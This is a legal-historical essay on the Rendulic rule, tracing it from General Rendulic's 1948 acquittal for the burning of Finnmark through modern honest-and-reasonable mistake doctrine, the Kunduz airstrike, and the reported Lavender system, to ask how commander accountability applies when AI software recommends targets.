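# The Rendulic rule and commander accountability for AI-assisted targeting errors

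## The Hostage case and Rendulic's acquittal for the destruction of Finnmark

Under the Rendulic rule, a court judges a commander's wartime decision by the information reasonably available at the time and disregards whatever came to light afterwards. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted in 1948 of one charge, the devastation of northern Norway. Lawyers now face the same question of how to judge a commander's decision when the commander kills civilians by mistake after software has recommended the target.

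The Rendulic rule is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how the parties to a war may fight it, regardless of who started it. A war crime is a serious violation of IHL for which a court can punish an individual. Many violations are not war crimes, so an attack can be unlawful without anyone being guilty of a war crime. Military necessity is the principle that permits measures needed to defeat the enemy, provided IHL does not forbid them. Rendulic and his fellow defendants tended to overlook that limit, and the tribunal spent a good part of its judgment restating it.

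### The trial

United States v. List, usually called the Hostage case, opened on 8 July 1947 and ended with the judgment of 19 February 1948. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the case, *The Hostages Trial*, the prosecution indicted twelve senior officers. One killed himself before the arraignment and another became too ill to continue. Most of the evidence concerned the Balkans, where German troops had shot civilians in reprisal for partisan attacks, up to a hundred for each German killed. The judges convicted eight of the remaining ten men and acquitted two, both chiefs of staff who had no authority to order such killings themselves.

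Rendulic was one of the eight. As commander of the Second Panzer Army, he ordered in September 1943 that fifty hostages be shot or hanged for each German killed and twenty-five for each German wounded. He also insisted that his corps commanders carry out Hitler's order to shoot Italian officers who resisted the Germans after Italy's surrender. Earlier, on the Russian front, he had passed on the order to shoot captured Soviet commissars. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* records that the tribunal found him guilty on three of the four counts and sentenced him to twenty years, with credit for the time since 13 September 1946. Lawyers remember him for his acquittal, which concerned only Norway.

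### The burning of Finnmark

In the summer of 1944, while Finland was still Germany's ally, Rendulic took command of the 20th Mountain Army in Finnish Lapland. Two of his corps stood in central Finland and a third on the Arctic coast, with 400 kilometres of impassable country between them. On 3 September Finland made a separate peace with the Soviet Union and gave the Germans fourteen days to leave, which was impossible. The two corps in central Finland had to fight their way out over about 1,000 kilometres of bad road, which took three months. In mid-October the army had to give up its four best mountain divisions, about half its strength, for the defence of Germany.

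Soviet forces attacked the northern corps on 7 October. They entered Norway on 18 October, reached the town of Kirkenes on 25 October and took up defensive positions near the Tana River, where their advance ended. They fought the Germans there for the last time in early November. These dates come from Nobuo Hayashi's article for the Lieber Institute, *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023).

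At the beginning of October the army had a limited plan. Rendulic's chief of staff, Hoelter, testified that the army meant to destroy roads, bridges, air bases and ports, along with any housing left empty after it had concentrated the population in fewer places. The larger plan came from Josef Terboven, who ran occupied Norway for Hitler as Reich Commissioner. On 26 October Terboven argued that the Soviets would invade and that the whole area should be destroyed. On 28 October Hitler ordered the army to burn down every habitable dwelling and remove the entire population by force, since too few people had left willingly. Rendulic issued a similar order to his own units the next day. The prosecution later quoted its remark that pity for the civilian population was "out of place". His lawyer quoted another clause, in which Rendulic asked his units to treat the evacuation as a relief measure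 for the Norwegians.

The army carried out the order thoroughly, burning villages and isolated houses, wrecking the ports, blowing up bridges and cutting communication lines. In its closing speech, the prosecution described destruction up to forty miles on either side of the only highway, and tens of thousands of people driven from home in the Arctic winter (Nuremberg Trials Project transcript). Soldiers marched off the able-bodied and sent the old, the sick and the children by ship. The judges found no evidence of deaths directly due to the evacuation, but they had no doubt about the scale of the damage, which was still visible three years later. The destruction at Hammerfest continued into January or February 1945, and Rendulic had left Norway for another command before it ended.

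### How the judges reasoned

The second count of the indictment charged Rendulic with wanton destruction not justified by military necessity. The governing rule was Article 23(g) of the 1907 Hague Regulations, then the main treaty rules on land warfare. It forbids an army to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war "urgently" require it, in the wording the judges quoted. Elsewhere in the judgment they used the stronger phrase "imperatively demanded". They tested the whole Finnmark episode against this property rule and made no separate ruling on the forced removal of the inhabitants.

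The judges first decided when a commander may plead necessity. They had refused to consider the plea for the Balkan killings, holding that the rules of war bind a commander even if obeying them means losing a battle or the war, and that necessity excuses a breach only where the rule itself allows it. Article 23(g) does allow it, and a retreating army that destroys what would help its pursuers may fall within the exception. Rendulic could therefore argue necessity for the destruction of houses and bridges.

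The judges then accepted most of the prosecution's case on the facts. They wrote that there was evidence the devastation had been unnecessary, that an examination in retrospect could well support that conclusion, and that the danger "did not actually exist". But they considered themselves obliged to judge the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and said they did not have to determine whether urgent military necessity had existed. They asked instead whether Rendulic had "acted within the limits of honest judgment" given the conditions then prevailing.

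The judges listed the conditions Rendulic faced. Excellent Soviet troops were pursuing him by two or three possible land routes, and he knew they had ships that could land troops behind his lines. Extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so he knew little about what the Soviets intended. His army had shrunk by half. The judges took the gun emplacements and foxholes still visible in Finnmark as evidence that the Germans had expected an attack. They found that under these conditions he "could honestly conclude that urgent military necessity warranted the decision made", and that he had committed no crime even if he had erred.

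This was a criminal trial, and in the general part of the judgment, also in the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, the judges had said that they would convict only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt of an act or omission from which they could infer a guilty intent. A commander who sincerely believes that he must burn a village to save his army does not intend wanton destruction. The acquittal is therefore a finding about Rendulic's guilt. The tribunal did not decide whether the devastation itself violated Article 23(g), and its reasoning is consistent with finding that it did.

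The judges cited no authority for refusing to use hindsight. The nearest thing to a source in the trial is a speech that Rendulic's counsel, Dr. Fritsch, gave two weeks earlier. According to the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript for 6 February, Fritsch argued that a court can assess a plea of necessity only by studying conditions at the time, never by what happened later. The tribunal's position is close to his, though other lawyers of the period could have put the point the same way.

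Elsewhere in the same judgment, the tribunal treated ignorance much more harshly. It held, in discussing Wilhelm List, the most senior defendant, that a commanding general in occupied territory must demand further reports when those he receives are incomplete, and cannot plead his own neglect as a defence if he fails to obtain the full facts. It said that another defendant, Walter Kuntze, could not close his eyes to what was going on around him and then claim not to have known. These passages concern crimes by a general's own side in territory he controlled, where he could obtain information by asking for it, whereas Rendulic was uncertain about an enemy who was hiding his plans. The two lines of reasoning are compatible only if someone examines how much of a commander's ignorance was unavoidable, and the tribunal hardly examined this for Finnmark.

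### "Honestly" or "reasonably"

Hayashi quotes the key sentence twice in his Lieber Institute article, once with "honestly conclude" and once with "reasonably conclude". "Honestly" is correct, since it appears in both contemporary law reports, the War Crimes Commission's and *In re List and Others (Hostages Trial)*.

Misquoting the tribunal's "honestly" as "reasonably" reads modern law back into the 1948 judgment. An honesty test requires only that the commander believed what he says he believed, so he can pass it even if he was careless or badly mistaken about something any competent officer would have seen. A reasonableness test adds an objective standard, which he can fail however sincere he was. Today's reasonable commander test applies such a standard, because it depends on whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have made the same decision.

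The tribunal's test seems to have been partly objective. The judges said that the facts had to be "such as would justify the action by the exercise of judgment", after the commander had considered all the factors and possibilities. They also said that the conditions were "sufficient" for an honest conclusion, and a defendant's sincere belief cannot by itself make conditions sufficient. But they did not explain what made the conditions sufficient, or say whether they had compared Rendulic with any other officer in his place. A later lawyer can therefore cite the same paragraph for a subjective or an objective test, although the word "honestly" in the decisive sentence favours the subjective one.

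### The case against the acquittal

The acquittal caused dismay in Norway, and historians have since given good reasons for that dismay. The fullest treatment is *Honest Errors?* (Hayashi and Lingaas, 2024), a volume by historians, lawyers and ethicists published for the seventy-fifth anniversary of the judgment. Its most damaging finding concerns Rendulic's state of mind, which is what the tribunal said it was judging. According to Hayashi's summary of the historians' chapters, documents from 1944 show that Rendulic thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region or the removal of everyone in it. He and his senior officers wanted to get the army out and regarded the rest as a distraction. Terboven had at first failed to win his support even for a voluntary evacuation.

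Terboven's reasons were largely political. The government-in-exile in London might have returned to a liberated part of Norway, which would have threatened both Vidkun Quisling's collaborator government and Terboven's own position. If Finnmark were emptied, the exiled government would have had no population to govern there.

The tribunal had already heard much of this. In the Nuremberg Trials Project transcript, Hoelter agreed under cross-examination that the order of 28 October went far beyond what the army had planned, that Terboven was involved in it and that political reasons had played a part. He said that Rendulic had contacted the High Command to try to keep to an earlier, milder order. When pressed on why the army had then obeyed, he said it did so "just because it was an order". Although that answer suggests that necessity had little to do with it, Hoelter also testified that the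 staff had seen from the start that total destruction would be the safest course militarily, and had held back out of consideration for the Norwegians with winter coming. "Not every military necessity has to be carried out", he told the prosecutor. If that was true, Rendulic could have disliked the order and still have honestly thought it militarily justified. The historians do not believe it was true, but a court that had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt might have hesitated to convict even with better evidence.

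The tribunal did not have better evidence, and the prosecution bears much of the blame. Norwegian authorities had sent several thousand pages to Nuremberg, but the American team had only a few of them translated. The prosecutors never submitted a report of May 1947 in which Rendulic told Norwegian interrogators that the destruction did not appear necessary and that some of it could have been avoided. In the volume, the lawyer Emily Crawford adds that the prosecutors did not challenge inconsistencies between key witnesses, including Rendulic, or press the political motives hard. Their closing speech supports her point about motives, since they mentioned Terboven's suggestion once and then attributed the burning to Rendulic's devotion to Nazism.

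The prosecutors also overreached on dates. They told the court that when Rendulic issued his order, none of his troops had seen a Russian for more than a week, which does not fit with the fighting near the Tana in early November. Their case was stronger on the later destruction. Rendulic's own counsel conceded that by the second half of November it was clear that the Soviets would not advance along the main highway, and justified the further burning by the danger of a landing from the sea in southern Finnmark. That fear may have been honest, but it concerned a different threat in a different place and needed its own assessment. The judges treated several months of destruction across a large province as one decision made on one set of facts.

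Rendulic's army received the order of 28 October from Alfred Jodl, a general in the High Command. The International Military Tribunal, which tried the leading Nazis, had counted the devastation of northern Norway among Jodl's crimes some 500 days before Rendulic's acquittal. Many Norwegians could not understand why Jodl was found guilty for transmitting the order when Rendulic was acquitted of carrying it out. The verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, because the judges of 1948 ruled only on what Rendulic could honestly have believed. But the earlier finding of guilt was a reason to examine his account carefully, and they seem to have accepted it without question.

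The last objection comes from Sean Watts, who wrote the volume's chapter on the origins of the rule and finds the legal basis of the acquittal thin. The judges only warned against applying the law too rigidly, without going through the treaties, customs and general principles from which a court normally derives a rule of international law.

Hayashi and Lingaas still accept the rule. Watts himself regards it as well settled by now, whatever its origins, and Hayashi thinks it would have emerged from another case if Rendulic had been convicted. Commanders always decide on incomplete information, and a court that blamed them for facts nobody could have known would be punishing them for bad luck. The tribunal could have adopted the rule and still found that Rendulic's error was not honest. This reply seems right. The evidence against him consists almost entirely of what he knew, said and wanted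 in the autumn of 1944, or later admitted about it. A ban on hindsight does not exclude such evidence, so a tribunal that applied the rule carefully might well have convicted him.

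## What the rule requires today: a mistake both honest and reasonable

The 1948 tribunal asked mainly whether Rendulic's belief was honest. Modern law still bars judging a commander in hindsight, but it also requires that the belief was reasonable and that the commander took practicable steps to check the facts. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who meets these requirements and still kills civilians has broken the law at all, and about whether one who fails to meet them has committed a crime.

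### How the rule entered treaty law

The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Several of its rules depend on what an attacker could know when deciding to attack. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack "which may be expected" to cause civilian losses that are excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack therefore breaks this rule if its planners expected excessive civilian deaths, even if nobody dies, but not merely because it kills far more civilians than anyone could have foreseen.

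According to Hayashi's Lieber Institute article, Sean Watts finds an implicit allowance for honest errors in treaty provisions of this kind, and further support for the rule in national laws and military manuals. Some states also stated the rule when they ratified the Protocol, and *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) quotes two of their declarations. Under Germany's declaration, the person responsible is to be judged on "all information available to him at the relevant time", not "on the basis of hindsight". Britain's declaration refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to commanders, which leaves more room to ask what they could have found out.

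The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but its Law of War Manual repeats the Article 52(2) definition word for word and tells commanders to decide in good faith on the information available to them. When joining other treaties, such as those on landmines and incendiary weapons, the United States also stated that commanders should not be judged in hindsight.

Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025), links the ban on hindsight to the purpose of the law of targeting, which is to guide a commander before the attack, when he can apply it only to what he knows. Nasu and Piątkowski both call this standard the Rendulic rule, a name that appears in neither the Protocol nor the declarations.

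### The two parts of the test

The rule requires that the commander sincerely believed the facts on which he acted and that a reasonable commander in his place could have believed them. In the volume edited by Hayashi and Lingaas, Yasmin Naqvi argues that the 1948 judgment already contained both requirements, in phrases such as "limits of honest judgment". Her reading of the judgment is generous, but the two requirements describe today's law well.

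The best-known formula comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who leaves a report unread fails this test even if he is sincere. Read literally, it is also stricter than the usual reasonable commander test, which clears a commander if any reasonable officer could have agreed with him. The Galić wording counts against him if any reasonable officer could have expected excessive casualties, even if others would have disagreed.

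Piątkowski applies the test to the German bombing of the Polish town of Wieluń on 1 September 1939, which some writers have defended as an error caused by faulty intelligence. Two reconnaissance aircraft flew ahead that morning to look for Polish troops but could not find the town in the fog, and the dive bombers took off anyway. Their commander may have sincerely believed that there were troops in Wieluń, but he attacked without waiting for the reconnaissance results, and Piątkowski concludes that no reasonable commander would have done so.

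Nasu is more sceptical of the objective part. He argues that a commander's assessment is inevitably subjective, and that objective tests of reasonableness suit police officers, who have more control over their surroundings than soldiers in combat. But he accepts that a court may find that civilians were targeted if a reasonable person could not have believed them to be combatants. This test is also objective, though it gives the commander the benefit of the doubt.

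### The duty to check

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, ignorance is not a complete excuse. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Marchant, in *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz*, gives the accepted meaning of "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, including military ones. A commander may weigh how long a check would take, how much it would clarify, what else the surveillance aircraft is needed for, and the danger to its crew.

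Because of this duty, a court judges the decision on both the reports the commander had and whatever feasible checks would have shown. This is compatible with the ban on hindsight, since the court still considers only what he could have learned before the attack. He cannot plead ignorance of a wedding party that a ten-minute drone flight would have revealed, for example, but he can if no feasible check would have revealed it.

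Hayashi writes that attackers who err because they failed to check their information act "unreasonably and in bad faith". "Bad faith" seems too strong, since a tired or overconfident officer can neglect a check while sincerely believing he has the right target. The distinction matters because carelessness and bad faith lead to different results in a criminal trial.

Some doubt usually remains even after all the checks are done. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but states differ over how much doubt triggers this duty. Nasu contrasts the British manual, under which the duty applies only if there is "substantial doubt", with the Norwegian one, under which attackers weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

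### Violation, war crime and personal guilt

After a mistaken strike, people often confuse three questions: whether the attack violated IHL, whether anyone committed a war crime, and whether a particular commander is guilty. A commander who skips a feasible check violates Article 57, but that failure is not listed as a crime in the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The crimes it lists include intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A war crime can also occur without the commander being guilty, for instance if an intelligence officer knowingly gives him the coordinates of a hospital and calls it a barracks.

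Lawyers dispute whether a reasonable mistake violates IHL. Naqvi holds that if the commander acted reasonably on the information available, nobody can establish a violation, even though he was wrong. Others think that an attack on civilians can breach the law even if nobody is to blame. Nasu reports that a United Nations group of experts on Yemen took a position close to this, warning that targeting errors amount to violations if they effectively remove the protection the law gives to civilians. Marchant cites Paolo Benvenuti, who criticised a committee that had reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor. In his view, the committee confused the responsibility of states with the guilt of individuals.

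Naqvi's view fits the treaty better. The rules on proportionality and precautions forbid only harm that an attacker could expect or avoid, so a commander who could do neither has complied with them. The ban on making civilians the object of attack has no such wording, which gives the other side its best argument. But that ban is in Part IV of the Protocol, which the declarations against hindsight cover, and a state that made such a declaration could hardly have meant to accept liability for unavoidable errors.

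The opposing case is stronger when the error began above the commander. Hathaway and Khan's *Mistakes in War* (2024), which does not mention Rendulic, examines the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties. It finds that mistakes are far more common than people generally acknowledge, and that some are the predictable result of a system that learns little from them. An officer who trusts such a system may be acting reasonably even if the state that runs it is not. If lawyers look only at the officer, they find no violation and the victims have no claim under IHL.

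A court can avoid this result by examining the state's conduct directly. In 2022 a civil court in The Hague held that the Dutch bombing of a walled compound at Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007 was unlawful because the information was insufficient for a reasonable commander to classify the compound as a military objective. It reached this decision without convicting anyone. Nasu objects that the court in effect made the government prove its innocence. But only the government held the intelligence, and it is hard to see how the victims could have proved what was in it.

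### Mistake of fact in the Rome Statute

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, crimes before the ICC normally require that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence, this means that he meant to cause it or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. Awareness of a risk is not enough. This departs from the Galić judgment, which held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as a wilful one. Nasu, who thinks Galić went too far on this point, notes that the drafters of the Statute deliberately left recklessness out. He fears that a recklessness standard would make a suspect of every commander who lawfully accepts some danger to civilians.

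Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, and scholars disagree about whether judges should add that requirement. Elies van Sliedregt, whom Piątkowski cites, thinks even an unreasonable mistake may excuse a defendant. Robert Cryer would read Article 32 together with the Statute's rule on commanders' liability for their subordinates, under which it can be enough that a commander should have known. Hayashi wants the ICC to apply the reasonable commander test, so that nobody can escape responsibility by refusing to look at the facts and commanders have a reason not to act recklessly on bad information.

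Hayashi's aim is sensible, but his position conflicts with the text. If a crime requires knowledge that the people under attack are civilians, a commander who carelessly takes them for fighters lacks that knowledge, and convicting him would punish negligence as if it were knowledge. Unreasonableness still matters as evidence, because the more absurd the claimed belief, the less likely he held it. A commander who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it may not be mistaken at all. Judges have had little occasion to settle the point. Piątkowski found in 2013 that no defendant before the ICC or the earlier special tribunals had pleaded such a mistake.

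An honest but careless commander may therefore have violated IHL and still be not guilty before the ICC, although national law may punish him for negligence.

### The Kunduz air strike

On 3 September 2009 insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base near Kunduz. The insurgents brought in villagers to siphon off fuel. At 1.49 the next morning American jets bombed the tankers on the order of the base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein. Among the dead were two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight. An Afghan commission counted 30 civilians among 99 dead, while the United Nations mission counted 74 civilian deaths.

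According to Marchant, Klein relied on three sources. A bomber crew saw armed men and about seventy people on the sandbank before leaving for lack of fuel. The two jets that followed sent infrared images too poor for anyone to tell fighters from villagers. An informant repeatedly said that only insurgents were there. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), Klein got the jets by declaring that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although they were not. He also rejected the pilots' suggestion that they fly low to scatter the crowd.

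Klein could have tried to learn more. The informant spoke through an interpreter, and some accounts suggest he actually said that the people were "all involved", which could describe villagers taking fuel. A leaked NATO report called reliance on this one man inadequate. Soon after the strike the pilots spoke to a surveillance aircraft whose crew offered to help if needed, and Marchant argues that Klein had a duty at least to ask for such support. By her account, he had seven hours to do so. The Court's timeline gives him less than six hours between the informant's first tip and the bombs, and about an hour and a half from the first aerial pictures. But the tankers could not move, so he would have lost little by waiting.

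Germany's Federal Prosecutor General closed the case in April 2010. *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, a set of extracts published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives his reasoning. He found no war crime, because Klein believed that no civilians were present and so did not intend to harm any. The evidence that Klein was sincere was good but not perfect. He had at least seven calls put through to the informant, it was the middle of the night, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. But in the cockpit transcript quoted by Marchant, the base tells the pilots that Klein was willing to sacrifice a hijacked driver if the driver was still alive.

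The prosecutor also ruled out murder under ordinary German law, on the ground that the strike was lawful under IHL. For this he had to find not only that Klein's belief was sincere, but that Klein had good reason for it and had taken the feasible precautions. He held that no further reconnaissance was possible in time. That finding is the weakest part of the decision, because Klein had two jets overhead and the target was stuck. Another check might not have changed anything, since the Taliban dressed like the villagers, but a better camera might have shown that some of the figures were children.

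A German parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2011 that Klein should not have ordered the strike, but accepted that he had acted to the best of his knowledge. The inquiry based its conclusion on the information available to it, which a court applying the Rendulic rule could not have done.

Hanan took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against him in February 2021. The court did not decide whether the strike was lawful, because he had complained only about the investigation. It found that the prosecutor had established the facts thoroughly and reliably, though it criticised Klein's part in early inquiries into his own conduct. *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR*, a 2021 Verfassungsblog commentary, called that finding unconvincing. Germany had paid $5,000 for each death without admitting liability. The ECCHR, the human rights group that supported Hanan, reports in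 *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case* that the villagers were disappointed that Klein was later promoted to brigadier general.

### Whose idea of reasonable

The test asks what a reasonable commander would have thought, but the villagers on the sandbank might have had a different idea of what was reasonable. Jeutner's *Empathy at War* (2024) treats the test as an exercise in taking another person's perspective, so it matters whose views and interests the imagined commander holds. If he is a typical officer, he may not consider the people being bombed. Jeutner cites psychological studies in which power made people worse at taking another's perspective. Jeutner would base the standard on the values of society at large.

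Soldiers can object that judges with no military experience may expect a commander to wait for information he could never have obtained. Rendulic complained later in life that he had to justify himself to people who, by their own admission, did not have "the slightest idea of war". The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian lives and military gains differently, and it left that judgment to the "reasonable military commander".

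The soldiers are right about feasibility. An officer knows better than a civilian how long a surveillance aircraft takes to arrive and how far to trust an informant. Jeutner's objection is stronger on proportionality, where the commander must also decide how many civilian deaths a military gain is worth. Military training gives an officer no special authority on that question. The German prosecutor wrote that even if Klein should have anticipated several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to destroying the tankers and killing the fighters around them.

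## When a commander relies on a machine's information or choice of target

At Kunduz, Colonel Klein relied on an informant his staff could call again and on pictures he could look at himself. An officer today may receive a name or a building from software that has searched more data than any staff could read. The Rendulic rule still protects him from being judged in hindsight, but it is less clear what "available", "honest" and "reasonable" mean when he knows little about how the software produced its answer.

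### Where the machine enters the decision

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe a targeting cycle in which commanders set goals, staff identify targets, forces carry out the attack and analysts assess the result. Militaries can use decision-support systems at any stage, though using them to set goals is still mostly an aspiration. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack. People decide in general terms what to attack, such as which types of vehicle, and the weapon later applies that decision to the particular objects its sensors detect.

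An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if a person accepts the recommendation and acts on it. In practice the distinction can be unclear. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds also makes a decision-support system operate almost like an autonomous weapon.

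The legal standard is the same whether a commander relies on a machine's information or on its choice of target. Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies the reasonable commander test to AI without mentioning Rendulic.

### The two accounts of Lavender

The hardest reported example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published allegations about it from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses the report as an illustration but warns that its facts are disputed. According to the officers, Lavender compared most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and gave almost everyone a score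 from 1 to 100. Signs of membership reportedly included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Anyone who scored above a set threshold became a potential target.

Fortune (2024) reports that the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put the system's accuracy at 90%, after which the military approved its extensive use. An extract in Longreads (2024) says officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence that led the system to flag a person. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

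The Israeli military denies that its software selects targets or that it uses the software unlawfully. IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that an entry in it is not enough to make someone a target. Under the military's procedures, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan also say that the software is used at a very preliminary stage, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers later review its suggestions in a "target room" and sometimes reject them.

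Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, thinks the accounts are compatible, because the military describes how the process should work and the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. He doubts that perhaps ten lawyers on duty could have properly reviewed the 3,600 targets the air force reported striking in 100 hours, or 36 an hour. But on those figures each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, so the tempo alone does not confirm the 20 seconds. A former American military lawyer, replying to Elliott, objected that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target and that anonymous sources should be treated with caution. Written procedures, though, are weak evidence of what tired officers did in October 2023.

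### "Available": data the commander did not see

The duty to make feasible checks extends to data inside a targeting system. Suppose a system flags a man because of his phone, and also holds a record that he bought the phone second-hand last month. That record was available if an analyst could have opened it in a few seconds, even if the screen did not display it, but not if finding it would have taken weeks.

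Filtering is more difficult, because an officer cannot ask for something he does not know exists. War on the Rocks distinguishes this problem from automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. An officer with automation bias gives too much weight to the recommended target among several plausible ones he can see, whereas filtering software removes the alternatives before he sees them. It would be unfair to blame him for a single omission he had no reason to suspect. But he normally knows that the system filters, and a court can ask whether he or his staff ever found out what it leaves out.

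Sometimes other people in the army know what the commander does not. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that analysts' doubts about old records before the bombing of a school at Minab, in Iran, suggest that commanders should have known of the risk. The doubts alone don't establish this, because a warning may never have left the analysts' office. But the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing, quoted by Wolf, held that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence on targets. If he never arranged for warnings to reach him, he is partly to blame for his ignorance. The 1948 tribunal took the same view of List, who had not asked for missing reports.

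A commander must check more when better technology makes more checks practicable. The same committee said that he must direct his forces to use available technical means to identify targets. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military burden, and software that can check an address against a current list of schools in one second imposes almost no burden. An army without such software is not at fault for failing to use it.

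Software can also make checking seem less feasible, by producing more targets than anyone has time to study. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that people will come to judge what is reasonable by this pace. A court can guard against that by asking who caused the hurry. Rendulic was short of time because a Soviet army was pursuing him, but a staff whose own software has produced thousands of names can usually slow down, unless the people named pose an immediate threat.

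### "Honest": a belief that repeats an output

A commander who trusts a machine can easily show that he was sincere, especially if automation bias led him to believe its output. A test of honesty alone would therefore protect the most credulous officers best. But even the 1948 tribunal expected a commander to exercise judgement. An officer who only repeats a machine's output has not done so, and he arguably fails that older, more lenient test too.

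A commander who knows that one flag in ten is wrong can sincerely believe that each flagged man is probably a fighter, but not that all of them are. The law lets him act despite some doubt. The reported check on Lavender's targets is a problem for the officers because it shows that they knew the system made mistakes and looked only for the ones they could spot at a glance. They reportedly assumed a mistake whenever the target was a woman, because they knew of no female operatives.

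The commander does not have to explain the output. Few officers could explain how a thermal camera works, but they can know how reliable it is at night or in fog. Wolf doubts that any reviewer could retrace a classification built from many weak signs in the time military operations allow. A reviewer could still use some of the underlying data to judge whether the result is plausible, or check the target for a feature the system has not used. The second check is probably worth more, because the officer's belief then rests partly on evidence that did not come from the machine.

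### "Reasonable": testing, error rates, old data and time

Reliance is reasonable if the commander has good grounds to trust the system in the conditions where he is using it. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers the choice of method and of the features that mark someone as a target, as well as each individual flag. The first precaution he proposes for a system like Lavender is to measure how often it wrongly flags civilians. That figure is needed to judge how much human review the system needs.

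Lavender's reported error rate of about 10% must mean that about a tenth of the people it flagged were not militants, or about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. A tenth of Gaza's civilians would be more than 200,000 people, several times the length of the list. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* adds that the mistaken flags were errors even by the system's own lax criteria.

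A measured accuracy rate holds only for the settings, population and period of the test. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 99% of the people who match every feature are lawful targets, but half of all lawful targets do not match every feature. If the commander accepts a 90% match instead, he finds more lawful targets but also flags more civilians. Elliott repeats an allegation that Israel's cyber-intelligence unit loosened Lavender's settings early in the war. If it did so after the sampling, Lavender's 90% accuracy figure no longer applied.

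Data also becomes outdated as people move house and phones change hands. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use, and Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. Woodcock and Dorsey write that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless rather than a genuine accident.

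Twenty seconds is long enough to confirm that a target is male, but little else. At that pace, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they would take 18,500 hours, which by a rough estimate 100 analysts working twelve-hour shifts could finish in a little over two weeks. The number of analysts is a guess, and delay has a military disadvantage, since some of the people on the list would have gone on fighting. But the officers themselves reportedly considered most of the people on it unimportant, which makes it harder to argue that the army could not wait.

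### One strike or the whole policy

In a hypothetical operation, a system flags 1,000 people as targets, and 90% of the flags are right. Each person then has a 90% chance of being a lawful target, which many officers would consider enough, but the expected number of errors is 100. If the errors are independent, the actual number will almost certainly lie between 70 and 130, and the chance of no errors is effectively zero (0.9 to the power of 1,000). If the errors cluster, for instance because the system mistakes members of a whole profession for militants, the total is harder to predict, but the expected number is still 100.

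Human review reduces the total by the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch. If they catch 80% of 100 wrong flags, 20 errors remain. If they check only whether the target is male, they catch the wrongly flagged women but miss every wrongly flagged man.

A court that examines one strike at a time could excuse all of these errors. Each officer can truthfully say that the target was probably a militant and that nothing he saw suggested otherwise. But whoever approved the system and the length of the reviews knew beforehand that dozens of strikes would hit the wrong person. The ban on hindsight does not protect him, because he knew the error rate when he made his decision.

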